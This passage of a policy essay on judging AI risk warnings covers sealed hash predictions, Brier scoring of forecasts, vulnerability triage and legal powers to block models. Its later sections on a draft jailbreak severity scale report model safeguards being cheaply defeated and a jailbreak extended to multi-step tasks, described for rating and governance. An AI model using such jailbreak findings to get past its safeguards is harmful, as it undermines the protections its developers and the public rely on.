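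Soghoian asks whether the NSA knew of the flaws behind the December warning before the companies did. The agency breaks other countries' codes as well as protecting American ones, so it may have an interest in keeping a weakness secret. Cryptographers cannot answer his question by studying the mathematics, but an inspector with access to the files could. The government has a process for deciding whether to disclose flaws it discovers or keep them for spying, but Soghoian doubts that it weighs the two options fairly.

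Legislators can also garble what they hear in private, as Senator Warner may have done with the Mythos test. They may be reluctant to embarrass an agency if they belong to the president's party, or eager to if they don't. Inspectors general are less partisan, but a president can dismiss them, as Trump did to more than a dozen in January 2025.

### Sealed predictions

In 1610 Galileo wanted credit for an observation of Saturn before he was ready to announce it, so he circulated a scrambled string of letters that he could later show spelled out his finding. The method had a weakness, because the same letters can spell more than one message. The astronomer Johannes Kepler rearranged them into one about the moons of Mars.

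A government can use a hash function, a public procedure that turns any text into a short fingerprint. With SHA-256, for example, changing one comma changes the whole fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint. The government writes down its claim, adds a long random number, and publishes the fingerprint of the combined text. On a promised date it reveals the claim and the number, and anyone can recompute the fingerprint in a second and check that it matches.

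The random number stops people from guessing the text. Without it, someone could combine a thousand algorithm names with a thousand possible dates, and a laptop would compute the million fingerprints almost instantly. With a 128-bit random number, each guess has more than 10^38 possible fingerprints.

When the warner reveals the text, a sealed prediction proves to everyone that the warner had written it by the day the fingerprint appeared and has not changed it since. It doesn't prove that the text is true, and it gives people no reason to take precautions before the text is revealed. It also can't show what the warner did not know. If the NSA sealed a file about a software flaw now, the fingerprint would not show whether the agency had found the flaw ten years ago.

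A dishonest warner can also seal many predictions and reveal only the successful ones. Someone who seals 20 independent guesses, each with a 5% chance of coming true, has a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95²⁰). To prevent this, the warner should number every sealed prediction and commit to opening all of them by a stated date, so that any left unopened count against the warner. Each prediction must also be specific, because a vague one is still hard to test after it is opened.

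Anthropic and OpenAI included no fingerprint in their statement of December 5. They could still publish one for a sealed document that lists the algorithms, the dates of discovery, the cost of the attack and a forecast of when criminals could first use it. This would take almost no effort and would not help attackers, and readers could later judge whether "no immediate threat" had been an honest description. The forecast is the most valuable part, because the mathematics will eventually become public, while officials can easily misremember how worried they were.

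### The reported halt to research

In early December *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies announced no pause on December 5. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) interprets their statement as resisting such restrictions, since they argued that other countries' labs would make the same discoveries. According to Soghoian's summary, Reuters reported on December 6 that the NSA had already shut down the research and had proposed that any continuing work require security clearances and give the agency a "first look" at findings.

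The NSA has a reasonable case, because a leaked attack cannot be taken back. But the proposed rules would make outside checking harder. The agency would see each finding before anyone else, decide what to tell the public, and influence which researchers could confirm it. Under such rules, Anthropic might not have been free to show its lattice results to outside cryptographers, and the panel that calmed fears about them could not have reviewed them.

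CIRG has asked for more openness, including reports of which systems the labs attacked without success and how hard they tried. Such reports would help people choose replacements and would usually reveal little. But publishing them now would be awkward, because readers would suspect that the labs had broken any algorithm missing from the list.

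## How to measure whether a warner can be believed

Outside experts can check the evidence behind a warning only if someone lets them see it, and officials who must act within hours can't wait for the result. Those officials can instead look at how the warner's earlier statements turned out. But this works only for statements that could have proved wrong, which excludes most official warnings about AI.

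### What makes a warning scorable

Scoring a warning requires a claim, a probability, a deadline and a rule for deciding whether the event happened. Someone has to record all four before anyone knows the outcome, either publicly or as a sealed prediction, and later compare them with what happened.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has scored political predictions for decades. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) explain how vague wording protects forecasters. "Might happen" can mean a probability as low as 10% or as high as 90%. When a prediction fails, the forecaster can also say that the event nearly happened or is still on its way. A deadline and a rule for deciding whether the event happened remove both excuses.

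The Five Eyes agencies could have made their June warning scorable by writing, for example, "There is a 70% chance that by December 31, 2026, cyber agencies in at least three countries will publicly confirm that an AI agent broke into a critical infrastructure operator." Anyone could then check in January 2027 whether that had happened.

Such questions are hard to word precisely. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI system that makes forecasts, gives an example that researchers use to test these systems: whether an infrastructure disaster costing more than $1 billion in a G20 country would be "widely attributed" to an AI cyberattack before 2025. The cost, the countries and the date are clear, but two honest judges could disagree about what counts as "widely".

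### Calibration and the Brier score

Suppose an agency warns fifty times that an event has a 20% chance of happening, and the event follows ten of the warnings. The agency is perfectly calibrated, because ten out of fifty is 20%, even though its false alarm ratio is 80%.

*On Individual Risk* (2014) treats overall calibration as a minimal "sanity check". Forecasters who fail it are doing something wrong, but passing doesn't prove much, because a perfect forecaster and one who knows only the long-run average can both pass.

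The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures more than calibration. Each forecast f is a number from 0 to 1, and each outcome o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The score is the average of

(f − o)².

Lower Brier scores are better. A forecast of 20% scores 0.04 if the event doesn't happen and 0.64 if it does. Someone who always forecasts 50% scores 0.25.

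Forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. If an official believes the chance is 20%, saying so gives an expected score of 0.16, where lower is better. Saying 5% to avoid looking alarmist gives about 0.18, and saying 50% to be safe gives 0.25. Statisticians call this kind of score a proper scoring rule.

In 1973 Allan Murphy, the meteorologist behind the cost-loss calculation, split the Brier score into three parts:

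Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error.

Uncertainty depends only on the base rate and is highest when the event happens half the time. Resolution measures how well the forecaster separates occasions when the event is likely from occasions when it isn't. Calibration error measures how far the stated probabilities are from the observed frequencies.

The table shows four hypothetical forecasters who face the same 100 occasions. The event happens on 20 of them. Two of the forecasters have the same skill because they pick out the same 20 occasions as dangerous. The event happens on 12 of those 20 and on 8 of the other 80.

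| Forecaster | Uncertainty | Resolution | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 0.16 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Always says 20%, the base rate | 0.16 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Skilled, says 60% on the dangerous occasions and 10% on the others | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Equally skilled, says 100% and 0% | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

The overconfident forecaster knows as much as the best one but scores no better than someone who always forecasts the base rate. An agency that presents every judgement as a certainty can lose all the benefit of its skill in the same way.

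A reviewer needs records of the occasions when an agency issued no warning to calculate resolution, just as for the false alarm rate. The agency could provide them by publishing a probability on a fixed schedule, as weather services do.

### How officials have scored

Intelligence agencies seldom measure the accuracy of their forecasts, partly because analysts seldom give probabilities as numbers. Analysts in one Canadian unit did, on a scale from 0 out of 10 to 10 out of 10. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, collected 1,514 forecasts from the unit's reports of 2005 to 2011 and had subject experts decide what had happened. One forecast gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months.

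The forecasts Mandel and Barnes studied were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their Brier score was 0.074, which is 0.240 for uncertainty, minus 0.182 for resolution, plus 0.016 for calibration error. The main fault was underconfidence, especially on hard questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers. When Mandel and Barnes used a formula to push the forecasts closer to 0 or 1, the typical gap between stated and observed frequencies fell from about 13 percentage points to about 4.

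That record is impressive, but it doesn't show how well the forecasters predict rare disasters. An uncertainty of 0.240 means that the events happened about 40% or 60% of the time. Mandel and Barnes also left out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because they were worded too vaguely for anyone to determine whether they came true. Including them with estimated outcomes raised the Brier score only to 0.090.

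*Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up by the same researchers, examined 3,622 forecasts, 2,013 of which they could score. The analysts were again well calibrated and somewhat underconfident, and the study found no sign that they did well mainly because their topics were easy.

In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), Dartmouth political scientist Friedman found the opposite bias. He surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, who estimated the chance that various statements were true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time. Their average Brier score, a measure of error on which lower is better, was 0.280, and about two thirds of them would have scored better by answering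 50% to every question.

The officials also leaned towards saying yes. Friedman asked half of one group how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS, and the other half how likely the reverse was. The two average answers to such pairs should add up to 100%, but over 280 questions they added up to 110%. An official who is asked only "How likely is an attack?" may therefore give too high a figure, and asking about the alternatives as well should help. Reading for two minutes about earlier participants' overconfidence improved the average score from 0.291 to 0.274.

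Much of the difference is probably because the Canadian forecasts came from written reports, while Friedman measured quick answers to a survey. A warning that an agency has drafted and reviewed for weeks should resemble the Canadian reports. One that officials decide on in an afternoon, like the June order against Anthropic, may be closer to the survey answers.

A track record is useful only if skill lasts, and the best evidence that it does comes from forecasting tournaments. In 2011 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, had five research teams compete to give the most accurate probabilities on more than 200 questions about world events, such as clashes between China and Japan. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock helped lead, won with volunteers. Its best method beat the simple average of forecasts from untrained volunteers working alone by 60%, and the other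 teams by 40%.

The project put the top 2% of its forecasters into special teams, and their performance did not slip back towards the average the following year. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), which covers more than 150,000 of the tournament's forecasts, also found individual skill surprisingly consistent over time. The organisers chose questions with sensible probability estimates between about 10% and 90%, so the finding may not extend to rarer events.

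Ordinary intelligence reports are harder to score because they rarely contain numbers, and an agency that writes only in prose can't be scored fairly even when it is right. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, re-examined a study by Stastny and Lehner in which a prediction market on a classified US network seemed to beat such reports, with a Brier score of 0.188 against 0.252. The reports' score came from five analysts who read them and estimated the probabilities they implied. Mandel pointed out that the analysts' own forecasts, made before they read the reports, scored 0.194, about as well as the market. Their readings of the reports also followed their own opinions, so 0.252 may reflect the readers as much as the reports.

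### What "unlikely" means

In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff put the chance that an invasion of Cuba by exiles would succeed at about 30%. They told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance", and he took that as encouragement. The invasion, at the Bay of Pigs, failed.

Governments have since given such words official meanings. The American ones are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from ODNI, the office that oversees the intelligence agencies. The British "probability yardstick" is in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

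| American term | Probability | British term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
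| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

The British government prefers to express probability in words because numbers could make judgements look more precise than they are. The British and American systems both separate the probability of an event from confidence in the evidence. The American rules forbid analysts to put the two in the same sentence, and the British add a rating of high, moderate or low confidence.

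The lowest band is a problem for warnings of catastrophe. A British analyst would use "remote chance" for both 0.1% and 4%, but a user with a cost-loss threshold of 2% should ignore a 0.1% risk and act on a 4% one. The American scale has no term for anything below 1%.

Readers also misunderstand words for probability. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people statements from American intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers meant by terms such as "very unlikely". With words alone, their ranges overlapped the official ranges by 32% on average. Adding the numbers in brackets raised this to 66%. A link to a table of meanings, or a pop-up box, helped much less.

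Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, thought the measure unfair to precise readers. Someone who took "likely" to mean 60–75% scored only 60%, even though that range is well inside the official 55–80%. With a fairer measure, agreement was 51% for the words alone and 82% when number ranges followed in brackets, so the advice to include the ranges still holds. The NCSC could follow it by writing "unlikely (25–35%)" each time. Officials could also choose words based on how people already interpret them. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, found that readers understood word lists better when researchers had built them this way.

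### How many quiet warnings prove anything

Scoring works slowly when events are rare. If each warning has a 20% chance of coming true, ten in a row will pass quietly about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). It takes 14 quiet warnings to bring that below 5%, a common standard for doubting a claim. For lower probabilities the wait is much longer:

| Stated probability | Quiet warnings in a row needed | Time needed at one warning a month |
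|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 5 months |
| 20% | 14 | 14 months |
| 5% | 59 | About 5 years |
| 2% | 149 | About 12 years |
| 1% | 299 | About 25 years |

These figures are for warnings that never come true. Smaller errors take more warnings to detect. If an agency gives events a 20% chance and they happen 10% of the time, a reviewer needs about 90 such warnings to have a good chance of noticing. One agency is unlikely to issue that many warnings about AI for many years.

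A long test doesn't guarantee enough events. *Large Language Models for Forecasting of Electricity Price Spikes* (2026) describes a test period in which the researchers projected 20 to 34 price spikes but saw five. They concluded that such tests should be sized by the expected number of events rather than by calendar time.

The Brier score also gives little credit for skill on rare events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 50 questions that have a 50% base rate and 50 that have a 5% base rate. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but guesses on the other questions scores about 0.125. One who knows only the base rate of the rare events but does moderately better than guessing on the common ones scores about 0.1. Lower scores are better, so the second forecaster ranks higher, even though the first would be more useful for warning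 of disasters.

Another proper rule, the logarithmic score, is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Suppose one agency puts the chance of a disaster at 0.1%, another puts it at 5%, and the disaster happens. Their Brier scores are nearly the same, at 0.998 and 0.903, but their logarithmic scores are −6.9 and −3.0, which much more clearly favour the agency that took the danger more seriously. The drawback is that a single forecast of 0% for an event that happens gives an infinitely bad score, so forecasters cannot safely claim certainty.

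### Getting more evidence

An agency can build a track record faster by forecasting the steps that lead to a disaster. Suppose a catastrophic cyber attack would require three developments, each with a 30% chance once the one before it has happened. The chance of all three is 2.7%, and a reviewer would need to see 110 warnings at that probability pass without an attack to cast doubt on the figure. For a single step forecast at 30%, nine warnings without the event are enough. The approach assumes that someone who forecasts the early steps well will also forecast the last one well, which may require a different kind of knowledge.

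Pooling records across agencies also helps. An agency that issues four 5% warnings a year needs about 15 years to reach 59 warnings, while ten such agencies together need about 18 months. The pooled record describes the average agency, so it can hide a careless one. The warnings must also be about separate events, so a reviewer should count a statement signed by five countries' agencies as one warning.

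Agencies can pool their probability estimates as well as their records. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* proposes that US intelligence agencies combine their forecasts of likely events, which would quickly show where they disagree. The average of many people's forecasts is usually more accurate than most of the individual forecasts, but a combined figure makes it harder for outsiders to judge which agency to believe.

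A reviewer can also grade the evidence behind a warning without waiting for the outcome. ODNI's directive already requires agencies to review their reports against standards such as describing the quality of sources, separating facts from assumptions and considering other explanations. A reviewer applying such standards could have flagged how much of the Iraq estimate depended on Curveball.

Such grades are less objective than outcomes. *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, an overview of recent research, reports that single raters applied the American standards inconsistently and that reliable grading took three or more raters. In *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, Mandel and Tetlock (2018) argue that agencies adopted many of their working methods without testing them, and that some of these methods may make analysis worse. An agency could test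 the standards by checking whether the reports with the best grades also have the best Brier scores.

### How a warner could cheat

An agency that knows it will be scored may stick to safe predictions. If it answers only questions with a 1% base rate, it can get a Brier score below 0.01 by always saying 1%, without knowing anything else. ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong, but scoring could encourage them to do so. The remedy is for outsiders to choose the questions, as the intelligence community did for IARPA's teams, and to compare the agency with others who answered the same ones.

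A warning can also change the outcome, and then an ordinary score may reward exaggeration. Suppose an agency thinks an attack has a 30% chance, and the government will shut the target down if the agency says more than 40%. If the agency honestly says 30%, the target stays open and the expected Brier score is 0.21. If it says 41%, the shutdown prevents the attack and the agency scores 0.17, which is better because lower Brier scores are more accurate. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) analyses this problem mathematically.

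The agency could instead state two probabilities for the event it warns about, such as 30% if nobody acts and 1% after a shutdown, and a reviewer would score the forecast whose condition was met. Nobody can test the other forecast. But over a long record, governments will ignore some warnings, and those cases will test the forecasts for inaction.

Many forecasts have to stay secret, so the public can't score them one by one. In the Canadian study, Mandel and Barnes got round this by publishing statistics on more than 1,500 forecasts and removing sensitive details from the few they quoted. Mandel works for a Canadian government research agency, so a sceptic might want an outsider to repeat the scoring. Other forecasts are already public. Britain's Defence Intelligence explains in *Communicating probability* that its regular public updates on the war in Ukraine use the yardstick's terms. Anyone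 could collect the updates that make predictions and grade them.

### Scoring forecasts of AI risk

The biggest obstacle is that a good score on ordinary questions may be weak evidence that a warner can predict catastrophes. Before the first results were in, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that tournaments suit extreme risks badly, because accurate feedback comes slowly and short-term events that stand in for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

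That year, 169 subject experts and superforecasters answered questions about threats to humanity in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known by 2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress, as in Todd's later scoring. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results AI systems later achieved on four tests, and experts had given 24.6%. Superforecasters had also given a 2.3% chance to AI systems reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025.

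Yet the correlations between accuracy on the 38 short-run questions and estimates of catastrophe by 2100 were all close to zero. A government therefore can't use these scores to decide whether to believe the pessimists or the optimists. This is a weak test, though, because the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed very little and only some of the questions were about AI. A larger record might still show a connection.

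*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) explains that scoring only the events that have already happened makes accurate forecasts look too low. Suppose an agency gives each of 100 AI disasters a 10% chance of happening by 2036, and one happens in 2027. A reviewer who scores only that event will conclude that the agency was far too complacent, although 99 forecasts are still open. A fair review would include only forecasts whose deadline has passed, whether or not the event happened.

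Researchers now have more forecasts to score. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. The institute published the fifth round in February 2026. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* says the institute's short summary left out nuances in the full report, much as news coverage did with the Five Eyes statement. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in how people read the results.

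Government agencies could answer the same questions as the panel. If CAISI and UK AISI gave probabilities for, say, AI-run attacks on power companies within a year, reviewers could compare their forecasts with those of the independent experts. Agreement wouldn't prove that either group was right about catastrophe, but an agency whose one-year forecasts were regularly less accurate than the panel's would have a hard time persuading people to believe its warnings about rarer events.

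The next group of questions from the 2022 tournament comes due in 2030. The institute plans to use them to find out whether people who forecast well over five to eight years differ from less accurate forecasters in their views on long-term risk.

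## Severity scales, expiry dates and reviews for AI warnings

Governments will have to act on AI warnings before any agency has had the years it needs to build a track record. They can still limit the harm from a wrong warning by deciding in advance how strongly to respond to each level of danger and when that response will end. Software security teams have used similar rules for about twenty years because they receive far more warnings than they can act on.

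### What software security learned about overload

Between mid-March and the end of December 2025, the US National Vulnerability Database published almost 40,000 newly reported software flaws, more than 130 a day. Security teams sort them with three tools, each with a different purpose.

| Tool | Question | Answer | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) | How much damage could an attacker do with this flaw? | A score from 0 to 10 | Ignores whether anyone is using the flaw |
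| Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) | How likely is someone to exploit it in the next 30 days? | A probability, updated daily | Ignores how much the affected system matters |
| Known Exploited Vulnerabilities list (KEV), kept by CISA | Has someone already exploited it? | Yes or no | Comes after the first attack and gives no ranking |

Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, tested EPSS and CVSS scores against CISA's list. Using only the scores available 30 days after each flaw was published, they selected the 5% that each system rated most urgent and counted how many CISA added to its list over the next 180 days. For 2025, they selected 1,919 of 38,368 flaws for each system. CISA later listed 40 flaws, of which 16 were in the EPSS selection and 5 in the CVSS selection. For the first quarter of 2026, the CVSS selection included 4 of the 11 listed flaws and the EPSS selection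 included 3, but 11 flaws are too few to show which system is better.

CVSS did badly in 2025 partly because it barely distinguished among the worst flaws. Flaws scored at exactly 9.8 filled 1,678 of its 1,919 places, and the researchers had to choose among the flaws tied at that score by publication date. Even the best possible choice among them would have caught only 9 of the 40.

Both systems had a false alarm ratio above 99%, though the true figure is probably a little lower, since attackers may have used some flaws without CISA noticing. A team that followed EPSS would have examined 120 flaws for each one that CISA later listed, and a team that followed CVSS would have examined 384. By the cost-loss calculation, following EPSS is still worthwhile if examining and fixing a flaw costs less than 1/120 of the loss from an attack, and following CVSS is worthwhile if it costs less than 1/384.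 Many companies meet these conditions but have far too few staff to examine and fix every flaw.

CISA's list looks far better on this measure. *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025) compared all three tools with security companies' reports of real attacks. Attackers had used 74.3% of the flaws flagged by the list, 4.9% of those flagged by EPSS and 0.5% of those flagged by CVSS. Earlier research had put EPSS at 45.5%, so the result depends heavily on which attacks the researchers count. The list also has an unfair advantage, because CISA adds a flaw only when it knows that someone has exploited it. It still misses some exploited flaws. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) describes a longer list of 4,599 flaws that a private company, VulnCheck, maintains.

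Waiting for better evidence can delay a warning until after attacks have begun. Of the 2025 flaws in Martinuz and Ceravolo's data that reached CISA's list of exploited flaws within about seven months, 70% were on it before the 30 days were up, so the researchers had to leave them out of the test. EPSS scores can also change quickly. The estimated chance of exploitation for one December 2025 flaw rose from 3.5% a week after publication to 64% three weeks later, and CISA listed the flaw in March.

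In June 2026 CISA applied these lessons in a rule that requires federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws fast and lets them put off the others (CISA, 2026). Securin, a security company, lists four tests: whether the flaw is on the list, whether the affected system is exposed to attackers, whether an attacker could automate every step, and whether a successful attack gives total control. If a flaw meets all four, the agency has three days to fix it and must also check whether intruders are already inside. Other flaws get 14 days, 60 days or until the next upgrade. Agencies must meet these deadlines from December 7.

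The permission to wait is the most useful part of the directive, because staff who are told that everything is urgent have to choose for themselves what to fix first, and they may well follow the headlines. But agencies still need enough staff to make the fixes. Tenable, citing Verizon's annual security report, says organisations fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. Few of those organisations probably doubted the list, so low compliance isn't always a sign of disbelief. In Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*, one executive asks who will make sure that agencies assess risks properly and don't just tick boxes, given the deep cuts to CISA's staff.

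### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Officials had no common scale for jailbreaks when they acted against Fable 5 in June. After the model returned, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was writing with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale has five levels: informational (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

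Testers score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the scores. The total sets a minimum level. Testers can raise the level if they think the scoring understates the danger, but they can't lower it. One axis, capability gain, measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, including other companies' models. If it takes the attacker no further, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however easy it is to find or use.

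Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in a very common piece of logging software that set off a worldwide rush for repairs in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find Log4Shell when no other tool could, the rating would have been well above zero. If someone jailbreaks a model today and it finds the same flaw, the rating is CJS-0, because every scanner already detects Log4Shell and the attacker gains nothing from the model's help.

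The technique behind the June order might score as follows, based on public accounts of it. This is an illustration, not an official rating.

| Axis | What it measures | The June technique |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools | None shown, since eight other models reproduced the exploit demonstration |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | Some, since the researchers used it on several pieces of code |
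| Ease of weaponisation | How little skill and effort it takes to produce a working attack | Middling, since it took several manual steps |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of it | Low while Amazon kept it private, high once the wording was public |

Based on Anthropic's evidence, the technique rates CJS-0 on the first row, so the other three rows don't matter. But nobody has published a test of it on harder flaws, where a capability gain would have put the rating above CJS-0. Although the scale can't replace that test, officials who used it would have known to run the test and would have had a reason to do so before the shutdown.

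### Weaknesses in the draft

The first two axes describe how much damage a jailbreak could do, as CVSS does for software flaws, and the last two describe how soon someone might do it, which is closer to EPSS. Software security keeps these measures separate, but this scale adds all four scores together. A jailbreak that scores 4 for capability gain and 1 on each other axis therefore gets the same total, 7, as one that scores 1 for capability gain and 2 on each of the others. The first might help a skilled gang break into a bank, while the second helps many amateurs do slightly more than they could before. These call for different responses, so a government would learn more from two separate numbers. The American colour-coded terrorism alerts also combined severity and likelihood. The scale for jailbreaks has no equivalent of the KEV list either, so a jailbreak that criminals are already using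 gets no extra points, though testers could use their discretion to raise its level.

The moving baseline is reasonable for rating one jailbreak but awkward for judging the whole industry. Anthropic's rating of a jailbreak falls whenever a rival releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the nonprofit FAR.AI, describes a test of four models' safeguards against requests for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. The testers could not reliably get past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but they defeated those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. If a cheap jailbreak of one model gives attackers the same help as jailbreaks of the others, those other jailbreaks all score low. Each company could then truthfully report that the jailbreak of its own model added nothing, while attackers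 as a group became more dangerous. A government would need a rating for the general level of danger as well as one for each jailbreak.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* points to missing context, since the same jailbreak matters far more in a model that can operate a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), which the think tank CNAS published while Fable 5 was still offline, addresses part of this gap with a rival scale. It also uses four axes, but one of them is depth, meaning whether a jailbreak works for a single question, a longer conversation, or a long task that the model carries out by itself. Depth would have mattered for Fable 5 because, according to CNAS, UK AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to multi-step tasks within days.

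The draft also covers only hacking. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* criticizes Anthropic for running an open reporting channel for cyber jailbreaks but a closed one for chemical and biological ones, and attributes the difference to outside pressure rather than the size of the risk. The criticism is only partly fair, because secrecy about biological weapons has an obvious justification. Still, a government that wants to grade a biological jailbreak has no comparable public scale.

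### Who should own the scale

The companies writing the scale also make the models it will rate. Resilient Cyber compares this to software makers running their own scoring system for flaws, and favors having an independent security body take over. Its author helped found a competing scale at one such body, OWASP. That scale covers many kinds of AI weaknesses and has reached version 0.8.

Self-scoring can be useful. In Martinuz and Ceravolo's data, most of the CVSS scores came from software makers and other contributors because the national database had often not scored the flaws itself. When the researchers discarded those scores, CVSS caught one of the 40 listed flaws instead of five. A regulator that refuses company ratings may end up with no rating. The greater danger is that a company can change the rules after seeing how they affect it. New versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling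 Policy, which sets out the safeguards that the company's more dangerous models need, took effect on April 29, May 26 and July 8, 2026. Anthropic publishes each version with the changes marked, so outsiders can at least see what changed. A scale that governments rely on should go further and apply changes only to later cases.

The scale has since moved from one company to an industry group that is not independent of AI companies. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, November 10, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, which leading AI companies founded, has proposed a rating modelled on CVSS. Its criteria are capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely follow Anthropic's draft. *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, in The Information, reports that the three companies plan to launch a safety standards body by early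 2027, without government oversight.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for Congress and the public, takes the opposite approach. Federal scientists and security agencies would set hazard levels for AI models, as the Department of Energy does for nuclear facilities, and attach safeguards to each level. Independent examiners would work inside the companies. The levels would cover loss of control and weapons of mass destruction as well as hacking, and the agencies would publish them within six months. That deadline looks optimistic, since nobody yet knows how to measure some of these hazards. Officials can also have motives of their own, as the June order's critics suspected. A workable compromise might be for companies to supply test results and for a body that neither sells models nor issues orders to set the rating.

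### What the law says about blocking a model

Ten days before the action against Fable 5, President Trump signed an executive order meant to handle such cases calmly. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary scheme in which developers can ask whether a new model counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The NSA director decides which models qualify, using a classified test of hacking ability.

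An earlier draft of the executive order allowed 90 days, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. PBS reported that Trump called off a signing ceremony in May because he disliked the text and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. Some officials had spoken of an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines, but the final order states that its testing section does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

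That sentence did not protect Anthropic because it limits only the testing section, and another clause preserves every department's existing legal powers, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. The order also covers only what happens before release, not what to do when someone finds a jailbreak afterwards. Developers therefore got a voluntary procedure with a time limit before launch, but the export rule they faced after launch was mandatory and had no time limit.

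The same order told the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws within 30 days, with companies taking part voluntarily. It is meant to stop several groups from scanning the same software, confirm that reported flaws are real, and decide which repairs come first. Inside Privacy notes that CISA gave the growing number of flaws found with AI as a reason for its own June directive. A clearinghouse could reduce this overload more than another warning would, because a confirmed flaw with a priority attached is far easier to act on than a raw report. The clearinghouse's success will depend on how it sets priorities, which the order does not specify.

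Congress had not settled the question either. The law firm Pillsbury describes a bipartisan discussion draft from the same week in June that would create a federal framework for AI and temporarily override some state laws. New York and California have laws on the most powerful models, but these mainly require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

The European Union has the clearest procedure. Under its AI Act of 2024, a panel of independent scientists can alert the European Commission's AI Office to a concrete risk from a general-purpose model. The office can test the model, and the Commission can then ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and fine it for refusing. The developer normally gets at least ten working days to reply. In an emergency the Commission can act first, but it must hear the developer's case as soon as possible afterwards and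 promptly review the decision. These powers are new, so it is unclear how well they would work in a crisis.

UK AISI tests models because developers let it, and it has no power to block one. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), an American law firm, overstates UK AISI's role when it writes that the British and European institutes "established direct oversight" of the most advanced models. CAISI's agreements with developers are also voluntary. An institute without powers may get franker cooperation from companies, but it needs somebody else to act on what it finds.

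### Matching the response to the danger

CNAS wants a standing process in which CAISI and the NSA receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, test them on other companies' models and rate the danger. The government would then choose a response that fits the rating: a patch for the specific jailbreak, a broader correction of the safeguards, access only for users with a verified identity, or a full shutdown.

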